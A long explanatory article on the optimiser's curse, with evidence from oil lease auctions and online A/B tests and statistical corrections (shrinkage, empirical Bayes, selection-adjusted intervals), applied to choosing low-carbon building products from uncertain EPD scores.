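The heavy-tail theorem describes a case of the regressional form, because its errors are pure noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact measure. They divide the extremal form into two types. In "model insufficiency", a simplified model is accurate enough in the usual range but fails outside it, as Bastani and colleagues' straight line does at the end of its range. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes. Their example is an instrument that reads wind speeds too low once the wind exceeds what it was built to measure.

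The causal and adversarial forms can involve the same act by different people. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which does nothing for learning. The failure is causal if the teacher is using the scores to pursue a goal, and adversarial if a school authority is using them and the teacher is responding to its incentives. Likewise, the failure is causal if a client switches software to get under their own carbon target, and adversarial if a consultant does it to win the client's business.

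Past data also helps more with some forms than with others. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can discount a high score by the amount of noise it probably contains. With normal errors, that means keeping the fraction ρ of the apparent saving. With heavy-tailed errors, the right discount grows with the score, and calculating it requires knowing the shape of the tail. Past data gives little or no warning of the extremal form, since records of ordinary products may not show where the relationship breaks. In the adversarial form, the correction itself can change the errors. If buyers start marking down EPDs from one lenient programme, for example, manufacturers can move to another.

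## Has the shortfall been measured where results can be checked?

Nobody can measure the true carbon of a chosen building, but winning options have fallen short of their estimates in two fields where results can be checked. An oil company eventually finds out how much oil a tract held, and an internet company can test a new feature again on users who played no part in choosing it.

A shortfall can have causes other than the optimiser's curse. Suppose a company expects its chosen projects to return 10% and they return 6%. If its estimates for the rejected projects were also four points too high, the company was too optimistic about all its projects. If prices fell after the choice, even a perfect method would have overestimated the returns. Selection is the likely cause only if the estimates were about right on average across all the projects, chosen and rejected, and conditions stayed the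 same.

### Oil leases

Oil engineers were the first to describe the problem as a "winner's curse". AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* recounts that the oil company Arco won everything it bid on at one lease sale, was short of money for a couple of years afterwards, and had Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell work on preventing a repeat. Their 1971 paper, quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*, proposed that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". A company's estimates could be right on average for all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the ones it won.

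Thaler describes a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid is usually well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid is above it, so the winner overpays.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, compared 4,050 bids for 1,200 tracts off Louisiana and Texas with what the tracts later produced. The US government leased the tracts between 1954 and 1969 through sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid what it had offered. The researchers calculated each tract's profit from drilling records, typical drilling costs and production up to 1980, with a projection for tracts still producing. They kept oil and gas prices at the level of the year of sale, adjusted for inflation, so the price rises of the 1970s don't affect the results.

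To look for over-optimism, they also calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. These are some of the results, in millions of 1972 dollars per tract:

| Bidder | Bids | Tracts won | Profit on tracts won | Profit if every bid had won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 426 | 164 | 3.25 | 5.09 |
| Standard Oil of California | 398 | 125 | 1.57 | 5.76 |
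| Standard Oil of New Jersey | 293 | 94 | 3.63 | 2.78 |
| Phillips | 128 | 33 | −2.76 | 2.56 |
| Texaco | 128 | 44 | −8.50 | −1.18 |
| All bidders | 4,050 | 1,200 | 1.63 | 3.76 |

For 16 of the 18 companies and groups in the full table, profits were lower on the tracts they won than across all the tracts they bid on. Phillips fits Capen's description well, because it would have made money on average if all its bids had won, but it lost money on the ones that did. Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on, so Hendricks and colleagues conclude that it consistently overestimated the tracts' value. Selection probably made its losses worse.

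The drop from $3.76 million to $1.63 million reflects more than the curse. The winning bid is the highest, so any tract would have been more profitable at a losing bidder's price, even if every company had known its exact value. Tracts with many bidders were also more valuable, and they count many times in the first average but only once in the second. Finally, bids differ from estimates, because a company that knows about the curse will offer less than it thinks the tract is worth.

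Some companies apparently did this. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that where tract values were very uncertain, individual firms bid less when they had more rivals, other things being equal. This makes sense because the highest of many estimates is likely to be more inflated than the highest of a few.

Other companies probably didn't reduce their bids enough. Hendricks and colleagues rescaled each company's bids while holding its rivals' bids fixed. Standard Oil of California would have raised its total profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting every bid by 70%. Most companies would have earned more by bidding less, although the best cut could be known only in hindsight and sometimes depended on one or two tracts.

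In unexplored areas, profits tended to fall as the number of bidders rose. With seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average, even though these tracts were valuable. The optimiser's curse would produce this pattern if bidders didn't allow for it. But Hendricks and colleagues point out that companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected, and lost money where more turned up. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

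Some bidders for tracts next to known oil deposits already owned a neighbouring tract and knew more about the geology. When they won, they kept 42% of the value of the oil and gas after drilling costs. Winners without a neighbouring tract kept 6%, and their average profit was about zero. These outsiders face a worse problem than random error, because a well-informed neighbour can outbid them for the good tracts and leave them the bad ones.

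### Online experiments

Internet companies have cleaner evidence from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with a random group who don't have it. The difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the feature's effect.

*On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used 1,026 experiments from one product team. The researchers randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and selected the 168 experiments whose first-half results were statistically significant at the 10% level. About 103 would have passed by chance if none of the features had any effect. They then looked at the second-half results for the same 168 experiments.

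The effects in the second half were typically smaller, and the difference was greater for experiments with fewer users. Changed conditions can't explain this, because both halves came from the same experiment. The second half wasn't used in the selection, so its estimates remained unbiased.

Deng and colleagues also measured how often a 95% confidence interval, the range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, held up when they compared the first half with the second. They did this for about 520 experiments and two measures:

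| Experiments included | User engagement | Page-loading time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Significant at the 5% level | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Significant at the 1% level | 82.4% | 77.5% |

The intervals failed about as often as they should over all the experiments, but nearly four times as often as they should among the significant results, which are the ones a manager would act on. The bottom row covers only 34 and 40 experiments, so its differences from the row above mean little.

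The largest effects needed the least correction, whereas in the earlier carbon example with heavy-tailed errors, the largest apparent savings were the least believable. An A/B test averages over a huge number of users, which makes its errors close to normal. The true effects seem to have a heavier tail, with many features doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot, so a very large test result is probably real.

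In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham (2019) checked 226 Facebook News Feed experiments against held-back data. Their adjusted estimates, which allowed for noise, had a 44% lower mean squared error than the raw ones. They also estimated that launching every feature with a positive adjusted estimate would produce a 40% larger total gain than launching those with a positive raw estimate. So noise affected which features looked worth launching, as well as how good they looked. But most of the improvement came from combining several measures of each feature, so neither percentage measures selection error alone.

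Data from held-back users show how far a winning version's estimated effect exceeds its true effect. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this excess from regret, the loss from choosing an option that wasn't the best. To estimate regret, a company also needs good data on the options it rejected. Unlike a building project, an A/B test provides some of this data, because some users try each version.

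### Adding up the winners

Companies often add up the estimated gains from everything they have launched, for example to decide which teams deserve more money. The bias in those estimates adds up too. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that running more experiments only makes the total more precise around the wrong value.

Researchers examined 123 past tests at Netflix under three rules for deciding which version to launch. For each test, they divided the users into groups, picked the winning version using all but one group, and measured its effect on the group left out. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The usual method, which uses the same users to pick the winner and measure its effect, overstated the total gain. Netflix keeps the actual amounts confidential.

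The bias also distorted the comparison between the two new rules. One looked far better than the other when the same users served both purposes, but they performed about equally on held-back users. Netflix adopted the one that had looked better. On held-back users, it still had an estimated 33% advantage over the existing rule, although the evidence for this was only moderately strong (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09).

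Checking the winner on a different measure doesn't solve the problem if the data come from the same users. Suppose a company chooses a feature because it increases engagement, then checks whether it also keeps subscribers. If the users who got the feature happened to be unusually keen, both results will look good. Under the default settings of Chou and colleagues' simulations, with a million users per version, their formulas give an estimated long-term gain exactly twice the true one. Splitting the users into ten groups, and using nine to choose the feature and the tenth to estimate its gain, with each group left out in turn, gives an estimate about 3.5% too low because each choice uses only nine-tenths of the data.

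Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* adds up the estimated effects of features that met a standard launch rule in Amazon's 2023 tests. The total is 1.000 on a scaled measure, with a 95% interval of 0.970 to 1.030. After a statistical correction for selection, it is 0.413, nearly 60% lower. Like the Monte Carlo range for the twenty-category building, the original interval is narrow but centred on the wrong number. The correction affects some teams much more than others, lowering one product group's total by 80%, from 0.030 to 0.006, and another's by 42%, from 0.073 to 0.042.

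Kessler calculated Amazon's 0.413 without measuring the launched features again. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which Deng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. In Kessler's simulations, the corrected total was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it was closer to the truth than the raw total except when the true effects varied more than twice as much as the correction assumed.

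Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, also worked on estimating the total effect of launched features. According to Deng and colleagues, Lee and Shen's correction works for a group of features but can't be applied to each feature separately.

### What can builders check?

A project team can check the quantities in an embodied-carbon score physically, for example by counting steel deliveries or measuring a slab's thickness.

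In *Influence of BIM's level of detail on the environmental impact of buildings*, Nawrocka, Machova and colleagues (2023) made a partial check of this kind by making two digital models of a four-storey timber apartment building in Denmark. The simple model had the level of detail usual in early design, with each wall made of uniform layers. The detailed model followed the construction drawings and included studs, fasteners and metal profiles. Neither model was a survey of the finished building.

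The stages of embodied carbon add up to 3.66 kg CO2e per square metre per year in the simple model and 4.19 kg in the detailed one, so the simple model was about 12% too low. Nawrocka and colleagues report 14.7%, which is closer to the difference as a share of the simple model's total. At the production stage, the simple model gave 0.31 kg, less than half the detailed model's 0.63 kg. Both production figures are small because the accounting subtracts the carbon dioxide that the trees absorbed and adds it back when the building is demolished.

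The errors for some individual materials were much larger, in both directions. The simple model ignored the space that studs take up in the timber-framed walls, so it put insulation at 1.35 kg instead of 0.78 kg. It put aluminium at 0.28 kg instead of 0.47 kg because it missed some thin metal parts. A designer using it would probably have tried to save insulation, although aluminium contributed more than any other single material in the detailed model. Overlaps also affect how much material is needed. A 5 m² roll of roofing felt covers only 4.27 m² when laid, so a roof needs 17% more felt than its area.

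The 12% is mostly over-optimism caused by leaving things out. It also partly reflects a change in carbon data, because the detailed assessment replaced some generic data with EPDs for specific products. It is not the optimiser's curse, because the researchers didn't pick this building for having the lowest score among many designs.

Nawrocka and colleagues mention the practice of adding 20% to early carbon estimates to allow for uncertainty. This could correct for typical omissions, but it makes no extra allowance for the winning option, whose quantities are more likely than the others' to be too low.

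A client could measure that extra error by paying for detailed models of the losing designs too. Suppose it scores five designs at the concept stage and then models all five in detail. If their carbon figures rise by 12% on average but the winner's rises by 18%, the extra six percentage points could be selection error or chance, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison over many projects.

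Carbon factors are harder to check because assessors can compare them only with other estimates. Splitting the users of an online experiment in half works because the random errors in the two halves are independent, but two carbon assessments of the same product can share errors.

A buyer could choose from the earlier list of fifty insulation boards using one set of assessments and check the winner with a second set. If the errors in the two sets were independent, the winner would score 205 kg on average in the first and 252 kg in the second, which would reveal the shortfall. If the two sets shared all their errors, the winner would score 205 kg on average in both, and the check would not reveal the shortfall.

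## How does shrinking scores towards an average correct them?

A buyer with only one set of scores can still correct the winning score by using the others on the list. If fifty insulation boards average 300 kg and one scores 205 kg, an experienced buyer will suspect that the 205 is partly luck. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler turn this suspicion into a calculation, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

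The buyer starts with a prior, a distribution of the true values that products of this kind usually have. The buyer then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each product's score, which gives a new distribution for that product's true value. The average of this new distribution is the posterior mean, and Smith and Winkler rank the options by it instead of by score.

If the true values and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean is the expected true value given the score, from the earlier formula:

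corrected score = m + ρ(S − m)

Here m is the average for products of this kind and ρ is the reliability ratio. The correction is called shrinkage because it moves every score towards m. For the fifty boards, m is 300 kg and ρ is 0.5, so the winner's corrected score is 300 + 0.5 × (205 − 300), or about 252 kg. That matches the average true value of the winning board. A board that scores 390 kg is corrected down to 345 kg.

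### Why the curse doesn't come back

A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates. If the buyer picks the lowest of those, why isn't that one too low as well?

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives the proof. The scores determine which board, k, the buyer picks. Given all the scores, the expected true value of board k is by definition its posterior mean, so the expected difference between the true value and the posterior mean is zero. This holds for every possible set of scores, so it also holds on average.

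A buyer knows a board's score but not its true emissions, so the useful average is the true emissions of boards with the same score. Boards that score 205 kg truly emit 252 kg on average, so their corrected score is 252 kg. Raw scores are also right on average, but only among boards with the same true emissions. For example, boards that truly emit 252 kg have raw scores that average 252 kg, which doesn't help a buyer who has only the score.

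Board k has the lowest posterior mean, so no other way of choosing from the same scores can give lower expected emissions. Each corrected score is right on average, so their sum is too. In the building with twenty product categories, the corrected scores add up to about 5,046 kg, the expected true total.

All of this assumes that the prior and the error size are correct.

### When the correction changes the choice

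When the errors are equal and all the scores are shrunk towards one average, the boards stay in the same order. The contractor therefore buys the same board but promises a saving of 16% instead of 32%.

Real EPDs vary in precision. Building Transparency's *Introduction to EC3 Uncertainty* (2023) points out that an average over a whole line of windows is less certain for any one of them than an EPD for that window alone.

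Unequal errors can reverse the order, as they did for the concrete and new-material frames earlier. To see how much the reversal depends on the prior, suppose two insulation boards come from a category with an average of 300 kg and a real spread of 30 kg. Board A has a vague EPD and board B a precise one:

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (kg) | 210 | 225 |
| Standard deviation of the error (kg) | 40 | 10 |
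| Reliability ratio | 900/2,500 = 0.36 | 900/1,000 = 0.90 |
| Corrected score (kg) | 268 | 233 |

B's expected emissions are 35 kg lower than A's. With the other figures unchanged, A's would be lower only if the category average were below 235 kg or the real spread were above 86 kg, so a buyer with only a rough idea of the average and spread can still be fairly confident in B. In closer cases, the choice will depend on the prior, which the buyer then has to defend.

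### Estimating the average and the spread

The prior can come from the list itself, an approach called empirical Bayes. The average score estimates m. The variance of the scores estimates τ² + σ², so subtracting the error variance σ² leaves an estimate of the real variance τ². For k products with equal errors, a standard version is

ρ = 1 − (k − 3)σ² / Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²

where S̄ is the average score. Using k − 3 makes the estimated share of error right on average when the scores are normal. If the squared deviations of the fifty boards add up to 88,200, then ρ = 1 − (47 × 900)/88,200 = 0.52, and the winner's corrected score is 251 kg.

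This formula is a form of the James–Stein estimator. Charles Stein showed that, with three or more normal means to estimate, the separate sample averages are never the best choice for minimising total squared error (Morris and Lysy, 2012). The estimator he then produced with Willard James has a lower expected total whatever the true means are, although shrinking towards the list's own average, as here, requires at least four means. The improvement in total error therefore doesn't depend on how the true values are distributed, but zero expected disappointment for the winner is guaranteed only if the assumed distribution is right.

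Efron and Morris applied Stein's method and its extensions to three problems, including baseball averages and the prevalence of a disease. In each, the resulting estimates had less than half the mean squared error of the raw averages.

A short list gives a poor estimate of ρ, though. If the true ρ is 0.5, an estimate from fifty boards has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With ten boards the standard deviation is about 0.3, so the estimate is hardly better than a guess.

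Tweedie's formula is more flexible, because it doesn't assume a shape for the prior. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. If the errors are normal and p(S) is the density of scores on the list, then

corrected score = S + σ² × (slope of ln p at S)

At the low end of the list, scores become more common as S rises, so the slope is positive and the correction raises the score. If the scores are normal, the slope is (m − S)/(τ² + σ²). For the winning board, the slope is 95/1,800, and multiplying it by 900 gives the same correction as before, about 47 kg.

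The buyer still has to know σ and estimate the slope at the edge of the list, where there are hardly any scores. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists estimate this slope from the effects of DNA variants across the whole genome, but fifty boards are far too few to estimate it well.

### Which products belong together?

A product's corrected score depends on its category's average. Suppose two boards both score 220 kg with ρ = 0.5, but the first board's category averages 300 kg and the second's averages 260 kg. Their corrected scores are 260 and 240 kg, so the second is the better choice.

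Grouping products too broadly can leave their scores almost uncorrected. Foster and Anderson point out that when producers make the same material with two technologies, the distribution of emissions may have two peaks instead of one. Suppose a list of reinforcing steel is half recycled bar, averaging 0.5 kg CO2e per kg, and half virgin bar, averaging 2.1. Within each half, the real spread and the error are both 0.1. A buyer who treats the list as one group finds a much larger real spread and calculates ρ as 0.98, so a recycled bar that scores 0.30 gets a corrected score of 0.32. If the buyer compares it only with other recycled bars, ρ is 0.5 and the corrected score is 0.40.

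But a narrow group may contain only a few products, which makes its average unreliable too. A hierarchical model therefore shrinks each product's score towards its group's average, and each group's average towards the average of all the groups. It shrinks the averages of small groups the most.

For example, suppose the true averages of different board types have a standard deviation of 40 kg, and scores within each type have a standard deviation of 42.4 kg. The average of three scores then has an error variance of 1,800/3 = 600, so its reliability is 1,600/(1,600 + 600) = 0.73. If three boards of a new type average 240 kg and the average across all types is 300 kg, the best estimate for the new type is 256 kg. If fifty boards had the same 240 kg average, the reliability would be 0.98 and the estimate 241 kg.

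Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu also used hierarchical models and independently reached an answer similar to Smith and Winkler's. Their paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", appeared a year later, in 2007. It studied decision trees with many two-way choices, while Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty. In simulations, Rogard, Lu and Gelman tested hierarchical Bayes and the parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted model, as ways to correct a tree's overstated value. Gelman thinks Smith and Winkler's paper is better and made a much stronger case that the problem matters. The 2007 paper has been cited three times in almost twenty years, which Gelman attributes partly to its title.

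### Exceptional products and slipped digits

Shrinkage is right on average for the winner, but it pulls the score of a truly unusual product too far towards the average. A board that truly emits 240 kg gets a corrected score of 270 kg on average, because the formula can't distinguish it from a higher-emitting board whose score is low by chance.

Shrinkage can pull an exceptional score too far towards the average, which statisticians call the Clemente problem. Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season, and used them to predict the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente led with 0.400, against a group average of 0.265. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2025) reports that shrinkage improved the predictions overall but predicted only 0.290 for Clemente,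 who finished with 0.346. The method kept less than a fifth of his early advantage over the group, while he maintained about 60% of it.

Pericchi and Pérez blame the normal prior, under which a player as good as Clemente is almost impossible. Replacing it with a heavy-tailed prior, the Cauchy distribution, raised the prediction for Clemente to 0.314 and cut the total squared error by 5%. The predictions for ordinary players barely changed.

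Online experiments provide better evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats on new samples. Shrinking every result by the common formula brought the estimates 12% closer to the repeats, by mean absolute error. An adaptive method that shrinks extreme results less brought them 21% closer. The repeats also contain errors, so both percentages probably understate the improvement. In simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails, the common formula did worse than no correction.

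The adaptive method replaces the prior variance τ² with a separate figure for each result:

vᵢ = ((Sᵢ − m)² + τ²) / 4

The further a score is from the average, the larger v becomes, and the correction eventually vanishes. That suits online experiments, where Deng and colleagues also found that very large results were usually real. It would be risky for carbon data. Here are both formulas applied to three insulation boards, with m = 300 and τ = σ = 30:

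| Board | Score (kg) | True value (kg) | Common formula (kg) | Adaptive formula (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical winner of fifty | 205 | 252 on average | 252 | 230 |
| New material with a correct score | 120 | 120 | 210 | 138 |
| Average board with a tenfold slip | 30 | 300 | 165 | 43 |

The adaptive formula is much fairer to the new material, but it leaves the error from the slipped digit almost entirely uncorrected. The common formula corrects that error by 135 kg, only half the correction needed, so the board with the slipped digit would still beat the typical winner of fifty.

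An engineer who knows what kind of mistake to expect can include it in the model. If 1% of records are ten times too low, a score of 30 kg is overwhelmingly more likely to be one of those errors than a board with emissions that low, and Bayes' rule gives a corrected score of about 300 kg. A score of 150 kg is harder to correct because it could reflect a new material, or an average board whose assessor left out half the emissions. A heavy-tailed prior favours the first explanation and a heavy-tailed error model favours the second, so the buyer's choice of model in effect decides the answer. Somebody has to check the record to find out how the manufacturer reached the figure.

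### Wrong priors and shared errors

A wide prior makes large savings seem plausible, so it is the less cautious choice here, even though people who are unsure about a prior often widen it to be cautious. If a buyer assumes the real spread of the fifty boards is 60 kg when it is 30 kg, ρ becomes 0.8 and the winner's corrected score is 224 kg, so the correction removes only 19 of the 47 kg of excess.

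With an extremely wide prior, the corrected scores are practically the same as the raw ones. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* presents this as a puzzle, because the correction is proven to give zero disappointment, yet choosing by raw scores does disappoint. The proof averages over true values drawn from the buyer's prior. If the boards really differed as much as a very wide prior implies, the best one would nearly always win and there would be little disappointment to correct. Choosing a wide prior out of uncertainty doesn't increase the boards' actual spread, so the buyer can still be disappointed.

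A wrong average matters less when all the scores are equally precise. If m is 20 kg too high and ρ is 0.5, every corrected score is 10 kg too high and the order stays the same. When some scores are less precise than others, the wrong average shifts them more, which can change the order.

Errors shared by a whole source are more serious. If one database understates every board's score by 40 kg, the average and every corrected score are also 40 kg too low. If only half the boards use a lenient set of rules that lowers their scores by 30 kg, the extra variation looks like real differences between boards. The estimated ρ then rises from 0.50 to 0.56, which weakens the correction when it should be stronger.

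A hierarchical model can include an offset for each EPD programme, but the scores alone aren't enough to estimate it. Norwegian boards may score lower because of Norwegian rules or because Norwegian factories run on hydropower. Konradsen and colleagues scored one window under the rules of four programmes, and calculations like theirs could separate the two causes.

The correction also assumes that the buyer sees every score produced for a product. Mudd and colleagues say that testing many different changes and launching the winners needs no further adjustment, but testing one change many times and keeping only the favourable tests does. Suppose a manufacturer commissioned four assessments of a board, with independent errors of 30 kg, and published only the lowest score. That score would be about 31 kg too low on average, even before a buyer compared it with other products. Shrinkage based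 on a 30 kg error that averages zero would remove only part of this bias.

### What would a buyer need to know?

To use the formula on a list of EPDs, a buyer needs a category average, the real spread within the category, and the size of each EPD's error.

Of the numbers needed for shrinking, averages are the easiest to find. *CLF North American Material Baselines* (Waldman, Habchi and Palmeri, 2026) gives industry averages for products including steel sections, timber and several kinds of insulation. The Carbon Leadership Forum (CLF), the research organisation behind the report, offers them as reference points for judging individual products. But they may not be the right averages for a list of environmental product declarations (EPDs). In an earlier edition, the CLF warned that its published ranges were probably too low for the whole market, because they covered only manufacturers that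 chose to disclose. If those manufacturers' products have less embodied carbon than the rest, a true industry average is too high a value to shrink EPD scores towards.

Information on spread is less complete. NRMCA, the American ready-mixed concrete association, began publishing averages in 2014 and only later added quintiles, the values that divide the results into fifths. If the scores are normally distributed, a buyer can estimate their standard deviation by dividing the gap between the top and bottom quintile boundaries by 1.68. That spread includes error, so the buyer still has to subtract the error variance from the variance of the scores to find the real variance.

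That leaves the error, which EPDs seldom state. RMI's *Improving the data and disclosure of the environmental impact of building materials* recommends that industry-wide EPDs give a mean and a standard deviation. openEPD Forum's *openEPD Interchange Format* already has fields for the mean, the relative standard deviation and the shape of the distribution, and allows software to assume that a missing uncertainty is large. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Interim Digital Data Format for EPDs* (2024) builds on the same format. However, manufacturers need reliable figures to put in these fields. EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026) lists the main changes in the new version of the international EPD standard. They mostly concern terminology, software verification and conflicts of interest, and don't include better reporting.

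Building Transparency calculates uncertainty factors for EPDs that rely on non-specific background data. Each factor is the gap between the mean and the 80th percentile. If the distribution is normal, that gap is 0.84 standard deviations, so a factor of 10% implies a standard deviation of about 12%. The factors don't cover mistakes or differences in accounting rules.

European rules could also complicate shrinking by requiring manufacturers to declare worst-case values. EPD International's *EPD Programme Operators Issue Call to Action on EU Construction Products Regulation* objects to this requirement, partly because there is no clear guidance on how to calculate such values. If one manufacturer added a margin of 5% and another 20%, their errors would no longer average zero, and a buyer would have to estimate each margin before shrinking the declared values.

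For now, the most usable figure is Foster and Anderson's rule of thumb that the production-stage carbon in an EPD is uncertain by at least about ±10%. They don't define the range statistically. For boards averaging 300 kg, 10% is 30 kg. If that is one standard deviation, the winner's corrected score is 252 kg, up from 205 kg. If it is a 95% range, the standard deviation is about 15 kg, and the same scores give a ρ of 0.87 and a corrected score of 217 kg. The contractor would promise a saving of 16% under the first reading and 28% under the second.

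## What can be done without a trusted prior?

A buyer who doesn't trust any estimate of the category's average or spread can collect new data instead. The contractor can pick the lowest-scoring of the fifty insulation boards, then report only its score from an independent second assessment. As in the earlier check on these boards, the second score averages 252 kg, the same as the winner's true value, while the first averages 205 kg.

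This works even if the contractor doesn't know how large the errors are. But the second score changes only the promised saving, because the contractor still buys the same board and saves 48 kg. The second score is also less precise than shrinkage with a correct prior. It typically misses the true value by 30 kg, compared with 21 kg for shrinkage.

To choose better, the contractor has to use the new data in the choice. The average of two independent scores has an error of 30/√2 = 21 kg, which raises the reliability ratio from 0.5 to 0.67. Picking the board with the lowest average saves 55 kg instead of 48, but the winning average is again too low, and correcting it takes a third assessment:

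| Choose on | Report | Assessments | Reported value (kg) | True value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score | First score | 50 | 205 | 252 |
| First score | Second score | 51 | 252 | 252 |
| Average of two | The same average | 100 | 217 | 245 |
| Average of two | Third score | 101 | 245 | 245 |

An honest report therefore costs one extra assessment, while the extra 7 kg of savings costs fifty.

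### When is a second carbon assessment independent?

Two assessors who use the same background database share some of their errors. Suppose each board uses a different resin, and half the variance in each board's error comes from the database figure for its resin. The winner's second score would then average 228 kg, which would reveal only half of the 48 kg shortfall. Averaging two such scores before choosing would save 51 kg instead of 55 kg.

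For a more independent check, the second assessor could start from the factory's energy bills and purchase records, ask suppliers for their own figures, and fill the remaining gaps from a different database. The assessor should also find out where that database got its numbers, because two databases can rely on the same original study. Rerunning the first calculation in new software checks the arithmetic but not the inputs.

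Checking the winner with a second database is compatible with the earlier advice to score every option with one database so that shared offsets cancel, because the first database is still used to rank all the boards. The second assessor can also rescore a few boards picked at random, to separate a general difference between the databases from selection error. If those boards score 20 kg higher on average in the second database and the winner rises from 205 to 272 kg, the general difference accounts for about 20 kg of the winner's 67 kg rise, and selection error or chance accounts for the other 47 kg.

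### Correcting the winner from one set of scores

Often nobody will pay for a second assessment. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's estimate without one, using only the original scores and the size of their errors. The correction accounts for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up.

Suppose the winning board scores 205 kg and the runner-up scores r. If the winner had scored above r, the contractor would have picked the other board, so a winning score can only come from the part of the distribution below r. If the winner's true value is T and errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the chance that a winning score is 205 or lower is

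Φ((205 − T)/σ) / Φ((r − T)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The corrected estimate is the T that makes this chance 50%, so it is too high as often as it is too low. The values of T that make it 97.5% and 2.5% are the ends of a 95% confidence interval. With σ = 30, the results depend heavily on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's score (kg) | Corrected estimate (kg) | 95% interval (kg) |
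|---|---|---|
| 295 | 205 | 146 to 266 |
| 221 (typical for fifty boards) | 234 | 150 to 416 |
| 206 | 828 | 204 to 3,525 |

The ordinary interval, which ignores selection, is 146 to 264 kg. A winner with no close rival needs little correction, because it would have won with almost any error.

The near tie gives an absurd answer. A board with very high emissions would rarely score below 206 kg, but when it did, it would usually score only just below. A winning score of 205 kg is therefore compatible with a huge range of true values. Anyone who knows insulation would rule out 3,525 kg, but this method doesn't use that prior knowledge.

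The same thing happens with real data. An earlier version of the paper, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), reanalyses an experiment in which 50,083 past donors each received one of 37 versions of a fundraising letter. The best version raised $1.52 per person and the runner-up $1.51. The corrected estimate for the best version was −$7.49, which is impossible because donations can't be negative, and its interval ran from −$47.66 to $1.42.

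One remedy is to accept a weaker guarantee. The intervals in the table are conditional, meaning they contain the true value 95% of the time for each board that might win. An unconditional interval only has to reach 95% on average over all possible winners. The simplest kind, called a projection interval, is wide enough to cover all fifty boards at once. Here it is 205 ± 98 kg, whatever the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

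Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid of the two in most cases. It applies the conditional correction but assumes that the true value lies within a slightly wider projection interval. The hybrid interval is about 149 to 320 kg for the typical runner-up and 200 to 322 kg for the near tie. For the fundraising letter, the hybrid gave an estimate of $0.20 and an interval from $0.19 to $1.47. The estimate is so close to the end of the interval that it is hard to use as a forecast, but the whole interval lies below the ordinary estimate of $1.52, which was therefore probably too high.

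The correction can also show that selection did not cause a disappointing result. In JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites, the San Jose site raised participants' earnings over two years by an estimated $6,500 or more. The government tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's effect was overestimated nearly 90% of the time. But in the real trial San Jose was so far ahead that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the effects at the new sites really were different, although they had to reconstruct some standard errors that the original researchers hadn't published.

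The trial's data could instead have been split, with one half used to choose a site and the other to estimate its effect. In the same simulations, the site chosen this way had a true effect that was $514 lower on average, a drop of more than a quarter.

All these intervals still depend on σ, the standard deviation of the errors in the boards' scores. If σ is 15 kg instead of 30 kg, the corrected estimate for the same two scores, 205 and 221 kg, falls from 234 to 209 kg. A buyer who can't say what ±10% means for an EPD doesn't know which σ to use, here or with shrinkage.

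### Newer methods

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, improve on the projection interval by concentrating on the winner and its close rivals. Their interval narrows towards the ordinary interval when the other options are clearly worse. Like the projection interval, it guarantees coverage only on average over possible winners.

Other methods add randomness to the choice. A buyer with only one score S per board can imitate a second set of scores by drawing a random number W for each board, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The buyer then chooses on S + W and reports S − W for the chosen board. If the errors are normal and the buyer has the right standard deviation, the errors in the two new scores are independent. Statisticians call this data thinning. The added noise makes the choice less accurate, so the contractor would save 39 kg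 instead of 48. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares this with data carving, which also chooses on S + W but estimates the winner's value from its original score, adjusted for how it was selected. This recovers some of the information that thinning discards.

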